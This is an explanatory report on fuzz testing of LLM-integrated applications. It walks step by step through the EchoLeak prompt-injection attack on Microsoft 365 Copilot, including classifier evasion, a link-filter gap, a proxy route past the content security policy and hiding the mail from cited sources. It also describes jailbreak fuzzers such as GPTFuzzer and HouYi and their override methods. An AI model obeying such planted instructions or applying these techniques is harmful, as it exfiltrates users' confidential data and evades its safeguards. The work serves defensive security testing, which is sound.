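# Fuzz testing in the security assessment of applications built on large language models

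## How fuzzing works and what a language model adds to an application

Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, is an automated way of testing software in which a tool called a fuzzer generates many variants of an input, runs the software on each one and checks for failures. Vendors and open-source projects have long used it to find security holes in code that reads images, documents or network traffic. More recently, researchers have applied it to LLM-integrated applications, which send input to a large language model (LLM) and show, store or act on its output. Examples include customer-service chatbots and assistants that read their users' mail and answer some of it. For these applications, the fuzzer varies prompts, documents, web pages or tool descriptions, and the tester checks whether the application leaks data, runs an attacker's code or takes an action its user did not ask for.

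Penetration testing and red-teaming both overlap with fuzzing. A penetration test is a scoped, time-limited attempt by skilled testers to break into a system and document how. Red-teaming means playing the adversary against a system or model to reach stated harmful goals, by hand or with automation. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, notes that attackers routinely fuzz during penetration testing. *PROMPTFUZZ* (Yu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) gives cost as the main reason to automate tests of language models. Experts who write attack prompts by hand work slowly, cannot cover every scenario and have to start again when the provider updates the model.

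The phrase "LLM fuzzing" also refers to using language models to fuzz ordinary software. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a system of LLM agents that picks out suspicious places in conventional source code and steers a fuzzer towards them. The system found 41 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 19 open-source projects, and the maintainers have confirmed 26 of them. *Fuzzing with Agents?* (2026) reports on having Claude write input generators for ordinary libraries, and *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing* (2026) reviews work in which models write test harnesses and sort crash reports. In all of this work the model is a testing tool, whereas in the fuzzing of LLM-integrated applications it is part of the target. Many fuzzers for LLM-integrated applications also use a second model to write test inputs, so the techniques overlap, but results from ordinary code are not evidence of whether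 a mail assistant will obey instructions in a stranger's email.

### From line noise to coverage feedback

Fuzzing began one stormy night in the late 1980s, when a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison was working from home over a dial-up connection. The rain put stray characters on the line, and he was surprised that they crashed basic Unix programs. The project's web page at UW–Madison, *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*, still carries the autumn 1988 class assignment that turned this into an experiment. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989), published in a journal the following year, reported the results.

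Their tool, fuzz, produced streams of up to 100,000 random characters and fed them to one utility after another. A script then looked for the memory dump that Unix writes when a program crashes. The team tried 88 utilities across seven versions of Unix, though not every utility on every version, and crashed or hung between a quarter and a third of those tested on each version. They deliberately used a coarse standard of correctness, under which a program failed only if it crashed or looped forever, so a program that printed nonsense still passed.

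That check is an example of an oracle, the testers' word for whatever decides whether a run counts as a failure (in security work, a security failure). The crash oracle is very practical because testers can use it without knowing what the program is for. The same script works on a text editor and a compiler. It also still finds bugs. In *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2021) repeated the exercise with barely changed tools and made 12% of the utilities they tried on Linux fail, 16% on MacOS and 19% on FreeBSD.

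Random characters have a weakness too, because they may not reach much of a program's code. In 1995, according to the same paper, the Wisconsin group sent random data to programs with a graphical interface, and most of it got no further than the code that unpacks incoming messages. As the group made the messages more like valid ones, the tests reached deeper and found more bugs.

Michal Zalewski's fuzzer american fuzzy lop (AFL), released in 2013, attacks the problem from the other end. It has no knowledge of the input format and instead watches what each input does inside the program. Zalewski, in *american fuzzy lop*, the guide that comes with the tool, sets out a loop that most later fuzzers share. Leaving out some housekeeping, it goes like this:

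1. Pick a seed. A seed is an input that the fuzzer keeps as a starting point for new variants, and the collection of them is the seed pool.
2. Mutate it. A mutation is a change that turns the seed into a new test input. AFL flips bits, adds or subtracts small numbers, inserts and deletes bytes, and splices two files together.
3. Run the program on the result. Before the campaign AFL adds a few instructions at each branch point in the program, so that every run leaves a record of the jumps it made between blocks of code.
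4. Apply the oracle. If the program dies from a fatal error or exceeds its time limit, AFL saves the input as a finding.
5. Keep inputs that show new behaviour. If the record contains a jump that no earlier run made, the input joins the seed pool. Then return to the first step.

Zalewski's blog post *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014) describes an extreme case of the loop. He used AFL to test a JPEG decoder, starting from a text file containing the word "hello". The decoder rejected the file. It also rejected a variant in which AFL had changed the first byte to the value that opens every JPEG, but it took a slightly different path through its code, so AFL kept the variant as a seed. A mutation of that seed got the second byte right and completed the file header. After about six hours on an eight-core machine and several hundred million runs, the seed pool contained a valid JPEG, a blank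 grey image 3 pixels wide and 784 tall. Blind mutation would have had practically no chance of producing it, because dozens of random changes would have had to be right at the same time.

A fuzzer's feedback is what it observes in a run and uses to choose the next inputs. AFL's feedback is edge coverage, the set of jumps between code blocks with a rough count of how often each occurred. Runs through blocks A, B, C, D, E and A, B, D, C, E visit the same blocks but make different jumps, so AFL can tell them apart. *Technical Details*, the notes on AFL that its successor project AFL++ maintains, compares AFL with blind fuzzing on the Unix program patch. Starting from a dummy text file, blind fuzzing reached 265 distinct jumps and AFL reached 2,597 in a comparable number of runs. AFL's own author measured this on only one program, but the tenfold gap leaves little doubt that the feedback caused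 the improvement.

Manès and colleagues classify fuzzers by how much information they use about the program being tested. A black-box fuzzer, such as Miller's, uses only the program's inputs and outputs. A white-box fuzzer analyses the program's internals in full, which is slow. A grey-box fuzzer such as AFL uses only partial information about the internals, which leaves time for more runs.

Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which continuously runs fuzzers on open-source code, has helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects, according to Liggesmeyer, Zamudio Amaya and Zeller (2025) in *Language-Based Protocol Testing*. Most of that work relies on the crash oracle. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) examined 1,068 OSS-Fuzz drivers, the small programs that pass a fuzzer's input to a library, and found that 81.1%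 of them do not check whether the library's output is correct.

### One request through an LLM-integrated application

Suppose a user asks a company's mail assistant to summarise today's mail and put any meetings in the calendar. The request passes through the stages below. The model an application runs on is its backend model, and a tool is a function the application lets the model call, such as one that creates an appointment or runs a command.

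| Stage | In the mail assistant | Where an attacker or damage comes in |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer's standing instructions on what the assistant does and must not reveal | A successful attack can expose this text |
| User input | The request for a summary and calendar entries | A hostile user can write instructions of their own |
| Retrieved content | Today's messages, which the application copies into the prompt | Anyone able to send the user a mail can place text here |
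| Model output | A summary, plus a request to call the calendar tool | The output can repeat private data or carry out a planted instruction |
| Parser | Ordinary code that extracts the tool's name and arguments from the output | Hostile arguments pass from the model into conventional software |
| Tool call | The calendar function runs with the user's permissions | Lasting harm happens here: a mail goes out, a file disappears, a command runs |
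| Result | The tool's reply, which goes back into the prompt or on to the user | A tool under an attacker's control can return new instructions |

An application is an agent if the model chooses which tools to call and in what order. An agent usually repeats the last four stages many times for one request, and each result it reads is another chance for untrusted text to enter.

The weak point is how the application combines these texts. According to Yu and colleagues, the developer's system prompt usually goes before the user's prompt, and the model receives both as its input. Developers can label the parts, and providers train models to give the system prompt priority, but no mechanism enforces that priority the way a well-written database query keeps code separate from data.

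In direct prompt injection, the application's own user exploits this by entering input that overrides the developer's instructions. Yu and colleagues give the example of a website that uses a model to label comments as advertising or not. An advertiser includes in the comment an instruction to disregard the task and return the label for "not advertising", and the filter lets the comment through.

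In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker plants instructions in content that the application reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a fuzzer for agents, describes a crafted email that gets an assistant to send the user's personal information to an address the attacker chooses. The attacker needs no direct access to the assistant or account on it. The paper lists two other routes for injection: the memory that some agents keep between sessions, and the third-party tools and add-ons that users install from public marketplaces.

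In security engineering, a source is a point where attacker-influenced data enters a program, and a sink is a sensitive operation that the data must not reach unchecked. For the mail assistant, the inbox is a source and the function that sends mail is a sink. In conventional software, an engineer can often trace the path from source to sink by reading the code. In the mail assistant, part of that path runs through the model, and an engineer cannot tell from the code which wording in a mail will lead to which tool call. That is a good reason to test by experiment, and fuzzing is the standard way to run such experiments in bulk. But the loop that produced a JPEG from "hello" relies on several properties that an LLM-integrated application lacks.

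### Where the classical loop breaks down

Mutation is the most obvious problem. Flipping a bit in a JPEG produces a nearly valid file, the sort that decoders mishandle, but flipping a few bits in an English sentence produces a misspelling or gibberish. Zhang and colleagues argue that conventional mutators would break both the syntax and the meaning of a prompt, and that an agent would reject the result. Providers also train their models to spot injected instructions, so even a grammatical request tends to look suspicious and be ignored if it has nothing to do with the user's task. A useful mutation therefore has to keep the text meaningful and make it more convincing.

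Fuzzing researchers knew a milder form of this problem before language models. Zalewski warns in his guide that AFL suits compact formats and does less well on wordy ones such as HTML or SQL, for which it accepts a dictionary of keywords. Liggesmeyer and colleagues work on network protocols, where altering a recorded exchange often makes it invalid because each message depends on the ones before. They instead write a formal grammar of the whole exchange and generate messages from it. Zhang and colleagues see something similar in agents and say that a tester needs to hold a conversation with the agent, whereas a classical fuzzer only delivers inputs. Their argument is brief, though the comparison with protocols lends it some support. The grammar method does not carry over, because nobody has a grammar of persuasive English like the one that can be written for mail-server commands. Testers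 usually use another language model instead. Yu and colleagues, for instance, use one to rephrase, shorten or combine existing attack prompts.

*FLARE* (2026) presents a fuzzer for applications made of several cooperating agents and measures it against other tools, including two conventional Python fuzzers, Frelatage and PythonFuzz. The conventional fuzzers' byte-level changes were meaningless noise, and the resulting formatting errors ended the exchange between the agents early.

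Code coverage is also a poor guide, because an application built on a language model can do different things while running the same code. In an image decoder, a new branch generally means that the program is doing something new, which is why AFL's feedback works. Zhang and colleagues give Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, as a counterexample. The agent's own code follows the same path whether it reads a file or overwrites one, and the difference lies in the text the model returned. Looking inside the model does not help much, since a neural network performs largely the same sequence of arithmetic whatever the prompt. Even coverage measures made for agents can reach their maximum too easily. *FLARE* reports that many present multi-agent applications are so simple that an ordinary run already covers their basic behaviours. *Fuzzing with Agents?* also repeats the familiar caution that reaching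 a piece of code is necessary for finding a bug in it but does not guarantee finding one.

A fuzzer for LLM-integrated applications can work as a black box, judging its inputs only by the application's replies and visible actions. If the tester has enough access to the application, the fuzzer can instead be greybox and record internal events other than branches, such as tool calls.

I think losing the crash oracle is the most serious of these problems, because without an oracle the other steps have no defined failure to search for.

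A mail assistant can send a user's password to a stranger without crashing. *ToFu* (2026) calls this kind of failure a "semantic security bug", in which a tool receives input of the right type but breaks a rule that its description implies. Its example is a file tool meant for a single project folder. The tool accepts a path that leads out of the folder to the system's password file, reads that file and reports success. The program's types treat the path as an ordinary string, and only the tool's English description limits it to the folder. Web addresses, commands and host names are also strings, and each needs a different rule, so no single check can replace the crash as the sign of a bug.

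The counts in *FLARE* suggest that a crash oracle misses most failures. *FLARE* found five crashes, one fewer than LLM-Fuzzer, one of its comparison tools. It also found 15 cases in which agents departed from their instructions, six in which they exceeded the permitted number of rounds, five omitted tool calls and four breaches of the speaking order between agents. The comparison tools found none of these. The figures show that crashes are a small part of what goes wrong, but not how much of the rest is dangerous. Most of these other failures are functional faults, and an omitted tool call is rarely a security breach.

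Fuzzing can detect any security policy violation that can be observed, not only crashes. Manès and colleagues define the oracle as a program that decides whether a run violates a specific security policy. Zalewski's guide already recommends making a program abort deliberately when, for example, two arithmetic libraries disagree on the same sum. But somebody has to state the policy. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains that this is hard for agents in general because the same query can have many acceptable answers, so correctness is "distributional rather than point-valued". A security tester has a somewhat easier task. To find out whether the mail assistant leaks a secret, the tester only needs to know whether the secret left the mailbox, not what a good summary looks like. Checks on actions and their effects are therefore more reliable than checks on prose, although a check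 that searches for the exact secret will miss a paraphrase or an encoded copy.

The remaining difficulty is that the same input can give different results. Miller's original tool let the tester fix the starting point of its random number generator so that anyone could repeat a test exactly. A file that crashes a decoder will also normally crash it again. A language model, however, generates text by sampling from a probability distribution over next words. *Fuzzing with Agents?* lists the resulting variation between runs of the same prompt among the threats to its findings. The variation compounds in an agent, because a different first tool call returns a different result, which shapes the next step. Variation makes both the oracle and the feedback less reliable. When a mutated prompt leads to new behaviour, the mutation may have caused it, or the original prompt might have produced it on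 a second try.

If an injection succeeds with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one success in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For an injection that works one time in twenty, a single run misses it 95% of the time, 20 runs catch it with a probability of about 64%, and it takes 59 runs to reach 95%. One success in twenty is enough for an attacker who can send thousands of emails. AFL could run its target several hundred million times to build a JPEG, but every run of an agent involves calls to a large model, and Zhang and colleagues allowed each of their test campaigns on a standard benchmark at most 100 runs. With so few runs, a tester can try many variants once or a few variants often enough to trust the results.

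## EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot: the risks that motivate testing

In January 2025 Aim Labs, then part of the security company Aim Security and now operating as Cato AI Labs, told Microsoft that an outsider could steal a company's internal data by emailing one of its employees, who did not have to open the email or click on anything. The attack, which the researchers called EchoLeak, worked against Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that Microsoft sells to organisations for use with their mail, files and chats. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025), who heads the lab, describes the attack step by step. Microsoft finished its patch in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and the flaw became public on 11 June.

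exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), titled with the flaw's number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, reproduces Microsoft's short advisory. The advisory describes "AI command injection" that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network, and it gives a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. According to the scoring details in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the score is high because the attacker needed no account and no action by the user, and the possible loss of confidentiality was high.

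Although EchoLeak is called a "zero-click" attack, the mail had no effect until the employee asked Copilot an ordinary question and Copilot's search picked it up as relevant. This condition offers little protection to somebody who uses the assistant every day.

### How the mail got data out

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It searches the organisation's data (the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats) for passages relevant to a question and copies them into the model's prompt. Only employees can talk to Copilot, but anyone who can email an employee can add text to the data it searches.

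The attacker therefore first had to get Copilot to retrieve the email. Aim Labs assumed that Copilot splits long documents into chunks and indexes each chunk separately, so it wrote one long email that touched on many everyday office topics. Copilot retrieved the email in response to questions on various subjects, though Ravia gives no success rate.

The mail next had to pass a classifier that Microsoft had trained to catch injected instructions before they reached the model. Aim Labs worded the mail as if it addressed a human reader and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let it through. Ravia partly attributes this to a shortage of realistic training examples. Instructions to employees are also normal in office mail, so a stricter classifier would presumably block legitimate mail too.

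The prompt to the backend model, GPT-4 at the time, then contained both a stranger's text and the company's confidential data. The model followed the stranger's instructions, picked out sensitive information and wrote it into a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text gets the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares the email to a low-privilege program that gets a more privileged program to open files for it.

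The attacker still had to get the data out of the company. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter caught only the common Markdown link syntax and missed a rarer one. A link would send the data only if the user clicked it, so Aim Labs used an image, which a browser fetches automatically when it displays a page.

Copilot was also protected by a content security policy, which tells the browser where it may load content from. The policy allowed images from only about thirty addresses and address patterns, most of them Microsoft's own, so the browser would not contact an attacker's server directly. Aim Labs searched the permitted domains for a service that would fetch an outside address on the browser's behalf. It found one in SharePoint, which required the user to accept an invitation first, and then one in Teams, which required no action from the user. The browser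 sent the data to Microsoft's server, which passed it on to the attacker.

Copilot also normally lists the sources of an answer. Aim Labs got it to leave the email off that list, which was unnecessary for the theft but would have made the theft harder to investigate.

An attacker could obtain anything in the model's context: the chat history, whatever Copilot had retrieved for the conversation, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation. This is less than the whole mailbox, but the retrieved passages are likely to include what the employee is working on. Ravia's claim of a complete compromise of "data integrity" goes too far, because he demonstrates only data theft and Microsoft scores the effect on integrity as low.

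Microsoft fixed the service on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia believes that no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. Microsoft told Aim Labs that no customer had been a victim, and the advisory lists the flaw as not exploited. Microsoft did not explain in the advisory which component it changed. This omission matters because fixing any one essential component would have stopped this chain but left the other weaknesses available for a new one.

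### Copilot in 2026

Cato AI Labs, the same team under its new name, published three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot in December 2026 under the name ReLeak. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), which relies on reporting by BleepingComputer, the attacks begin as EchoLeak did, with an email that sits in the inbox until Copilot retrieves it for a legitimate request. The data then leaves through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. In the code attack, a documented block on outgoing traffic from Copilot's sandbox (the isolated environment where it runs code) failed. Microsoft closed the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and the team knows of no real attacks.

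About eighteen months after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, attackers could still get in through email and get data out through images. The new attacks may rely on different gaps, so the original patch didn't necessarily fail. But they suggest that Microsoft had closed particular routes without separating outsiders' text from company data.

Attackers can also use add-ons. *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* is PromptArmor's account of a flaw it found in Microsoft's agent Copilot Cowork, involving Skills, which are packages that extend what the agent can do. A malicious Skill could read commands from an attacker's server and send back anything the agent could reach, including Outlook mail, SharePoint files and chat history. The attacker did not need to get an email past a classifier, because the malicious instructions came with the Skill.

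Other vulnerabilities were disclosed in 2026. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* reports another leak in the same product, and again customers did not need to act. The Next Web describes SearchLeak, in which one click on a genuine Microsoft link could expose mail, calendar entries and files. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* covers CoSnitch, a chain of flaws that combined malicious web addresses with lasting changes to Copilot's memory.

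These cases all involve Microsoft, but they are not grounds for ranking its security below that of its competitors, because widely used products attract researchers and Microsoft publishes notices for flaws it has already fixed on its own servers. When EchoLeak became public, the software developer Willison (2025) wrote that he had seen the same kind of data theft in a dozen products. He attributes it to a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. A useful mail assistant nearly always has the first two, so much of the practical defence consists of restricting how it can send data out.

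### Six risks and two lists

Data theft is only one risk. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, maintains a top-ten list of risks for LLM applications and another for agents. OWASP (2026) published the current LLM list in August 2026. OWASP (2025) released the current agent list in December 2025, although its title includes "2026". According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the LLM list covers a model as a component of an application, while the agent list covers a model that acts through tools and carries memory between sessions.

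The table sorts the main risks by the harm a tester would look for. OWASP groups them differently, so some matches are approximate.

| Risk | Example | LLM applications, 2026 | Agentic applications, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of data | A stranger's mail causes Copilot to send internal data to an outside server. | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack |
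| Unauthorised actions through tools | An assistant reads a hostile mail and deletes files its user wanted to keep. | LLM03 Excessive Agency | ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation |
| Code execution on the server | A model passes an attacker's text to a function that runs it as a program. | LLM10 Improper Output Handling | ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution |
| Exhaustion of resources | One cheap request sends an agent into hundreds of paid model calls. | LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | No dedicated entry |
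| Poisoned memory | An assistant stores an instruction from a web page and follows it in later sessions. | LLM01 Prompt Injection | ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning |
| Malicious add-ons | A user installs a Skill that sends the agent's files to an attacker. | LLM04 Supply Chain | ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |

Code execution and resource exhaustion are practical risks, since fuzzers have found both kinds of flaw in open-source agent servers. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives EchoLeak as its example of goal hijack.

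EchoLeak fits several entries because the lists mix causes with harms. The attacker gained influence through prompt injection, improper output handling let the data out, and the resulting harm was disclosure. Testers need both kinds of entry when fuzzing, using the causes to choose which inputs to vary and the harms to decide what the oracle should detect. Entry numbers also change between editions. Improper Output Handling was fifth in 2025 and is now tenth, so a tester working down the list would reach it last, even though OWASP has widened it to cover programs that automatically fetch outside resources named in a model's answer, which is the behaviour EchoLeak exploited.

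In 2026, OWASP checked its ranking against incident records for the first time. According to Invicti, the records covered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. A vote among practitioners counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one quarter. The practitioners put prompt injection first, but the incident data alone would have left it out of the top ten. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, in Infosecurity Magazine, quotes OWASP's explanation that teams fight injection hard and so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

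That may be part of the reason, but the counts may also be low because of how flaws enter the databases. Microsoft states in its EchoLeak advisory that it published the entry only for transparency, since customers didn't need to take any action. If a provider fixes its own service and publishes nothing, the flaw never gets an entry. Invicti goes further than OWASP and concludes that low counts mean the defences are working, but the data can't support that. The counts are also a poor measure of harm, because an entry can describe a serious flaw with no known victims, as EchoLeak's does.

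### What a fuzzer would have needed

Ravia describes a manual search and does not mention a fuzzer. No reported experiment tests whether a fuzzer could have found EchoLeak, so we can only reason about it. That analysis is useful because it shows how much of the work is building the test environment.

A tester could set up a small organisation with its own Copilot subscription and invented data. The fuzzer must email each variant from an outside account so that it passes through the real filters. Once Copilot's search has indexed the email, the fuzzer asks Copilot a question from an employee's account. Each test case therefore consists of an email and a question, and the fuzzer has to vary both. A fuzzer that typed only into the chat window would test direct injection and could never find this flaw.

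The fuzzer could have a language model rewrite the mail, for instance by turning an order to an AI into an office procedure. Random character changes would also be worth trying because they might help with retrieval. Search systems often represent each passage as a list of numbers, called a vector, and compare two vectors *a* and *b* by their cosine similarity, *a*·*b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which equals 1 when they point the same way. Using an OpenAI model that produces such vectors, Ravia found that character changes could lower the similarity between a text and its altered copy to 0.7, which was below the score for two phrases on unrelated subjects. Altered copies of one instruction could therefore have quite different vectors and match many different questions. Ravia expected a language model to understand the altered copies anyway, but he reports no test of that. Aim Labs did not use the method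 on Copilot because it did not know how Copilot's search represents text.

The second requirement is a canary, a unique random string that the tester hides in the data the application should protect. Here the tester could put it in an internal document and label it as a password, so that a model looking for sensitive information would choose it. The string must not appear in the mail. Security products often open links in incoming mail, so a visit to the attacker's address proves little by itself. If the request also contains the canary, something must have read the internal document.

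The oracle fails a run if the canary reaches a server outside the organisation. Checking only for browser connections to unfamiliar sites would have missed EchoLeak, because the employee's browser contacted only a Microsoft domain. The tester therefore has to search the full address of every outgoing request, including requests to trusted domains, or run a server that stands in for the attacker's and records what it receives.

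An attacker can also evade this search by splitting up the secret. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) mentions ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT that sends data one character at a time through a list of prepared addresses. No single request contains the secret, so the oracle would have to reassemble the sequence. Reprompt, the article's main subject, worked by having the consumer version of Copilot perform each action twice, because the protection against leaks applied only to the initial request. A fuzzer that stopped after the first blocked attempt would have wrongly recorded the defence as successful.

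A strict oracle also gives the fuzzer very little to learn from. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a mail has an even chance at each of four stages: retrieval, the classifier, the model and the exit. The whole chain then works in one run out of 16, and the tester needs 47 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. If the exit is always blocked, the fuzzer records nothing but passes, however well the earlier stages go. It would do better with feedback from partial progress, much as AFL built its JPEG one accepted byte at a time. Useful signals, in order, would be:

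- Copilot retrieves the mail.
- The model's answer contains the canary.
- The answer puts the canary into a link or image address.
- The browser tries to load that address, even if the content security policy blocks it.
- The canary arrives at the outside server.

An outside tester can see the last two and often the displayed answer. Microsoft could log all five, which would make its own fuzzing greybox and much more efficient.

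Testers could check the link filter without running a model. Markdown has a limited set of notations for links and images, so a conventional fuzzer could generate thousands of combinations from a grammar, pass each through the filter and check whether it fails to remove an outside address. These tests take little compute, are repeatable and would very probably have exposed the gap that Aim Labs found. They also fit OWASP's advice to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model and to limit what its output can reach.

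The Teams service would have been much harder to find. Rewording an email is unlikely to produce the exact URL of an obscure Microsoft service that fetches other URLs, and Ravia describes "tedious digging" through the permitted domains. A tester could give the fuzzer a catalogue of such services, but someone would have to compile it first. Without one, a well-equipped fuzzer would probably have found the version of EchoLeak that requires the user to click a link, but a person would still have had to work out how to remove the click.

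## Chatbots and applications built on one prompt: GPTFuzzer, HouYi and PROMPTFUZZ

A chatbot is much easier to fuzz than a mail assistant. The tester sends a message and reads the answer, without setting up a mailbox, waiting for a search index or watching outgoing traffic. Researchers built the first prompt fuzzers for such targets in 2023 and 2024 and tested them mostly on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Those models and the success rates measured on them are long out of date, but later tools still choose seeds, rewrite prompts and judge answers in similar ways.

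### GPTFuzzer

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adapted AFL's loop to chat models. Its fuzzer looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a request its provider trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks are templates that give the model a story or a role to play, with a gap for the attacker's question. In one example from the paper, a template worked on one version of ChatGPT but failed on the next. After the researchers added some text at the beginning, it worked on both. If such a small change can revive an old attack, it makes sense to automate the changes.

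GPTFuzzer starts with 77 human-written templates. It picks one as a seed and has ChatGPT change it in one of five ways: writing a new template in the same style, combining it with another template, adding text at the beginning, shortening it or rephrasing it. GPTFuzzer then inserts a harmful question into the new template and sends the prompt to the target model. A smaller language model classifies the answer as a jailbreak or a refusal. If it labels the answer a jailbreak, the new template joins the seed pool. AgentVigil, a later fuzzer for agents, reuses GPTFuzzer's five mutators.

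Unlike AFL, GPTFuzzer discards every template that does not succeed, so it can't build an attack from near misses the way AFL built its JPEG. Testing each template on many questions partly makes up for this, because in the runs with 100 questions, one success was enough to keep a template.

The best of the original templates worked on 99 of 100 questions against ChatGPT, so they hardly needed improving there. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta with more safety training, was much harder to attack. The best template worked on 20 questions, and for 46 questions, none of the 77 templates worked. Starting with the five best templates, GPTFuzzer got answers to all 46, using an average of about 22 queries per question. When it started with only the templates that had never worked on this model, it still got answers to 21 of the 46 within a limit of 500 queries per question.

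Yu and colleagues also ran the fuzzer on three models at once, then tested the five best templates on new questions and on models the fuzzer had not attacked. At least one of the five worked for more than 60% of the questions on GPT-4 and Google's Bard, and for more than 90% on Claude 2. An attacker could therefore run the fuzzer on a cheap model and send only a few prompts to an expensive one.

Most of the attacks' effectiveness came from the seeds. The researchers admit that the new templates often resemble the old ones in wording and structure, and that the fuzzer has difficulty finding new kinds of attack. They also warn that a provider may block anyone who sends as many queries as the fuzzer does. The same four researchers presented this line of work at a leading security conference as *LLM-Fuzzer* (2024), which concludes that many models remain severely vulnerable to jailbreaks even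 after safety training.

### Choosing the next seed

A fuzzer with a large seed pool has to divide its queries between seeds that have done well and seeds it has barely tried. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds. A common solution, UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound"), gives each seed *j* a score and picks the highest:

score = *x̄*<sub>*j*</sub> + √(2 ln *n* / *n*<sub>*j*</sub>)

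Here *x̄*<sub>*j*</sub> is the share of the seed's trials that succeeded, *n*<sub>*j*</sub> is the number of times the fuzzer has tried the seed, and *n* is the number of trials across all seeds. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, and this bonus shrinks as the fuzzer tries the seed more often.

Suppose the pool has two seeds and the fuzzer has run 22 trials. The first seed succeeded in 6 of 20 trials, so its score is 0.30 + √(2 ln 22 / 20), or about 0.86. The second succeeded in 1 of 2, so its score is 0.50 + √(2 ln 22 / 2), or about 2.26. The fuzzer tries the second seed next, mostly because that seed has had only two trials. After nine consecutive failures with it, the fuzzer would return to the first seed.

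The formula in the GPTFuzzer paper multiplies the bonus by an adjustable constant and divides by *n*<sub>*j*</sub> + 1, so even a seed with no trials gets a score. With the constant set to 1, the example scores become 0.84 and 1.94, and the choice stays the same.

Yu and colleagues used this rule only as a baseline, because they worried it would spend most of its queries on descendants of one seed that succeeded early. Instead, they arranged the templates in a tree, with each successful mutant attached to the seed it came from. To choose a template, the fuzzer starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest score. It usually continues to the end of a branch, but sometimes stops early at random so that older templates are selected again. After the test, it updates the score of every template on the path, with a smaller reward for a longer path.

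On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best template from the tree search worked on 60% of the questions, compared with 55% for UCB, 37% for random choice and 29% for taking the seeds in turn. Each figure is based on only 100 questions, so the tree search's five-point lead over UCB could easily be chance. Tree search and UCB both favour successful seeds, and their lead over the other two methods is large enough to suggest that this helps.

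### HouYi: attacking the product

GPTFuzzer tests a model on its own. A product built on a model adds a prompt, formatting and processing steps, which can hinder attacks. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, found this when they tried known attacks on ten commercial applications, including chatbots, writing assistants, code generators and business tools. They used three direct injection methods: adding a command to ordinary input, breaking up the prompt with special characters, and telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. They combined each method with three harmless questions and ran every combination five times.

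Seven of the ten applications resisted every attack. Two chatbots answered some of the questions, as they are designed to do, and a tool that writes web pages produced a page containing the requested phrase. The researchers considered both results weak evidence that the attacks had worked.

Much of this resistance seems to have been accidental. Several applications treated the user's text as data to analyse, so the model wrote about the injected command without obeying it. Others showed only output in a fixed format, or timed out on slow answers. One decision-making assistant first rephrased the user's input, which removed the special characters before they could take effect.

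The researchers designed their own attack, HouYi, to get around these obstacles. They based it on SQL injection, an attack on databases in which the hostile input closes the developer's query so that the rest runs as a new command. A HouYi prompt has a part that looks like normal input, a separator that makes the application's own task seem finished, and the attacker's request. HouYi first uses a language model to infer what the application does and what format it expects, based on the documentation and sample answers. It then tries to make the application answer a harmless question with a known answer. If this fails, it changes the normal-looking part and tries another kind of separator. Once a combination works, HouYi keeps it and moves on to a harmful request.

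HouYi uses feedback but is not strictly a fuzzer, because it works through a short list of strategies instead of mutating a growing pool of seeds. The survey *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025) classes it as a black-box attack whose parts improve through feedback. HouYi belongs in the history of fuzzing because it shows that a product-level test has to handle formatting rules and time limits, which GPTFuzzer's templates would also have run into.

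For the larger test, the researchers added 26 applications and set five goals, such as revealing the developer's prompt, writing a program or composing spam. They ran each attack prompt five times and checked the results by hand. Liu and colleagues report that 31 of the 36 applications were vulnerable and that ten vendors confirmed the findings. Notion, Writesonic and Parea allowed the researchers to name them. The reported success rate of 86.1% is the share of applications on which at least one goal succeeded, not the share of successful attempts. On most of the vulnerable applications, though, the attacks worked in all five runs.

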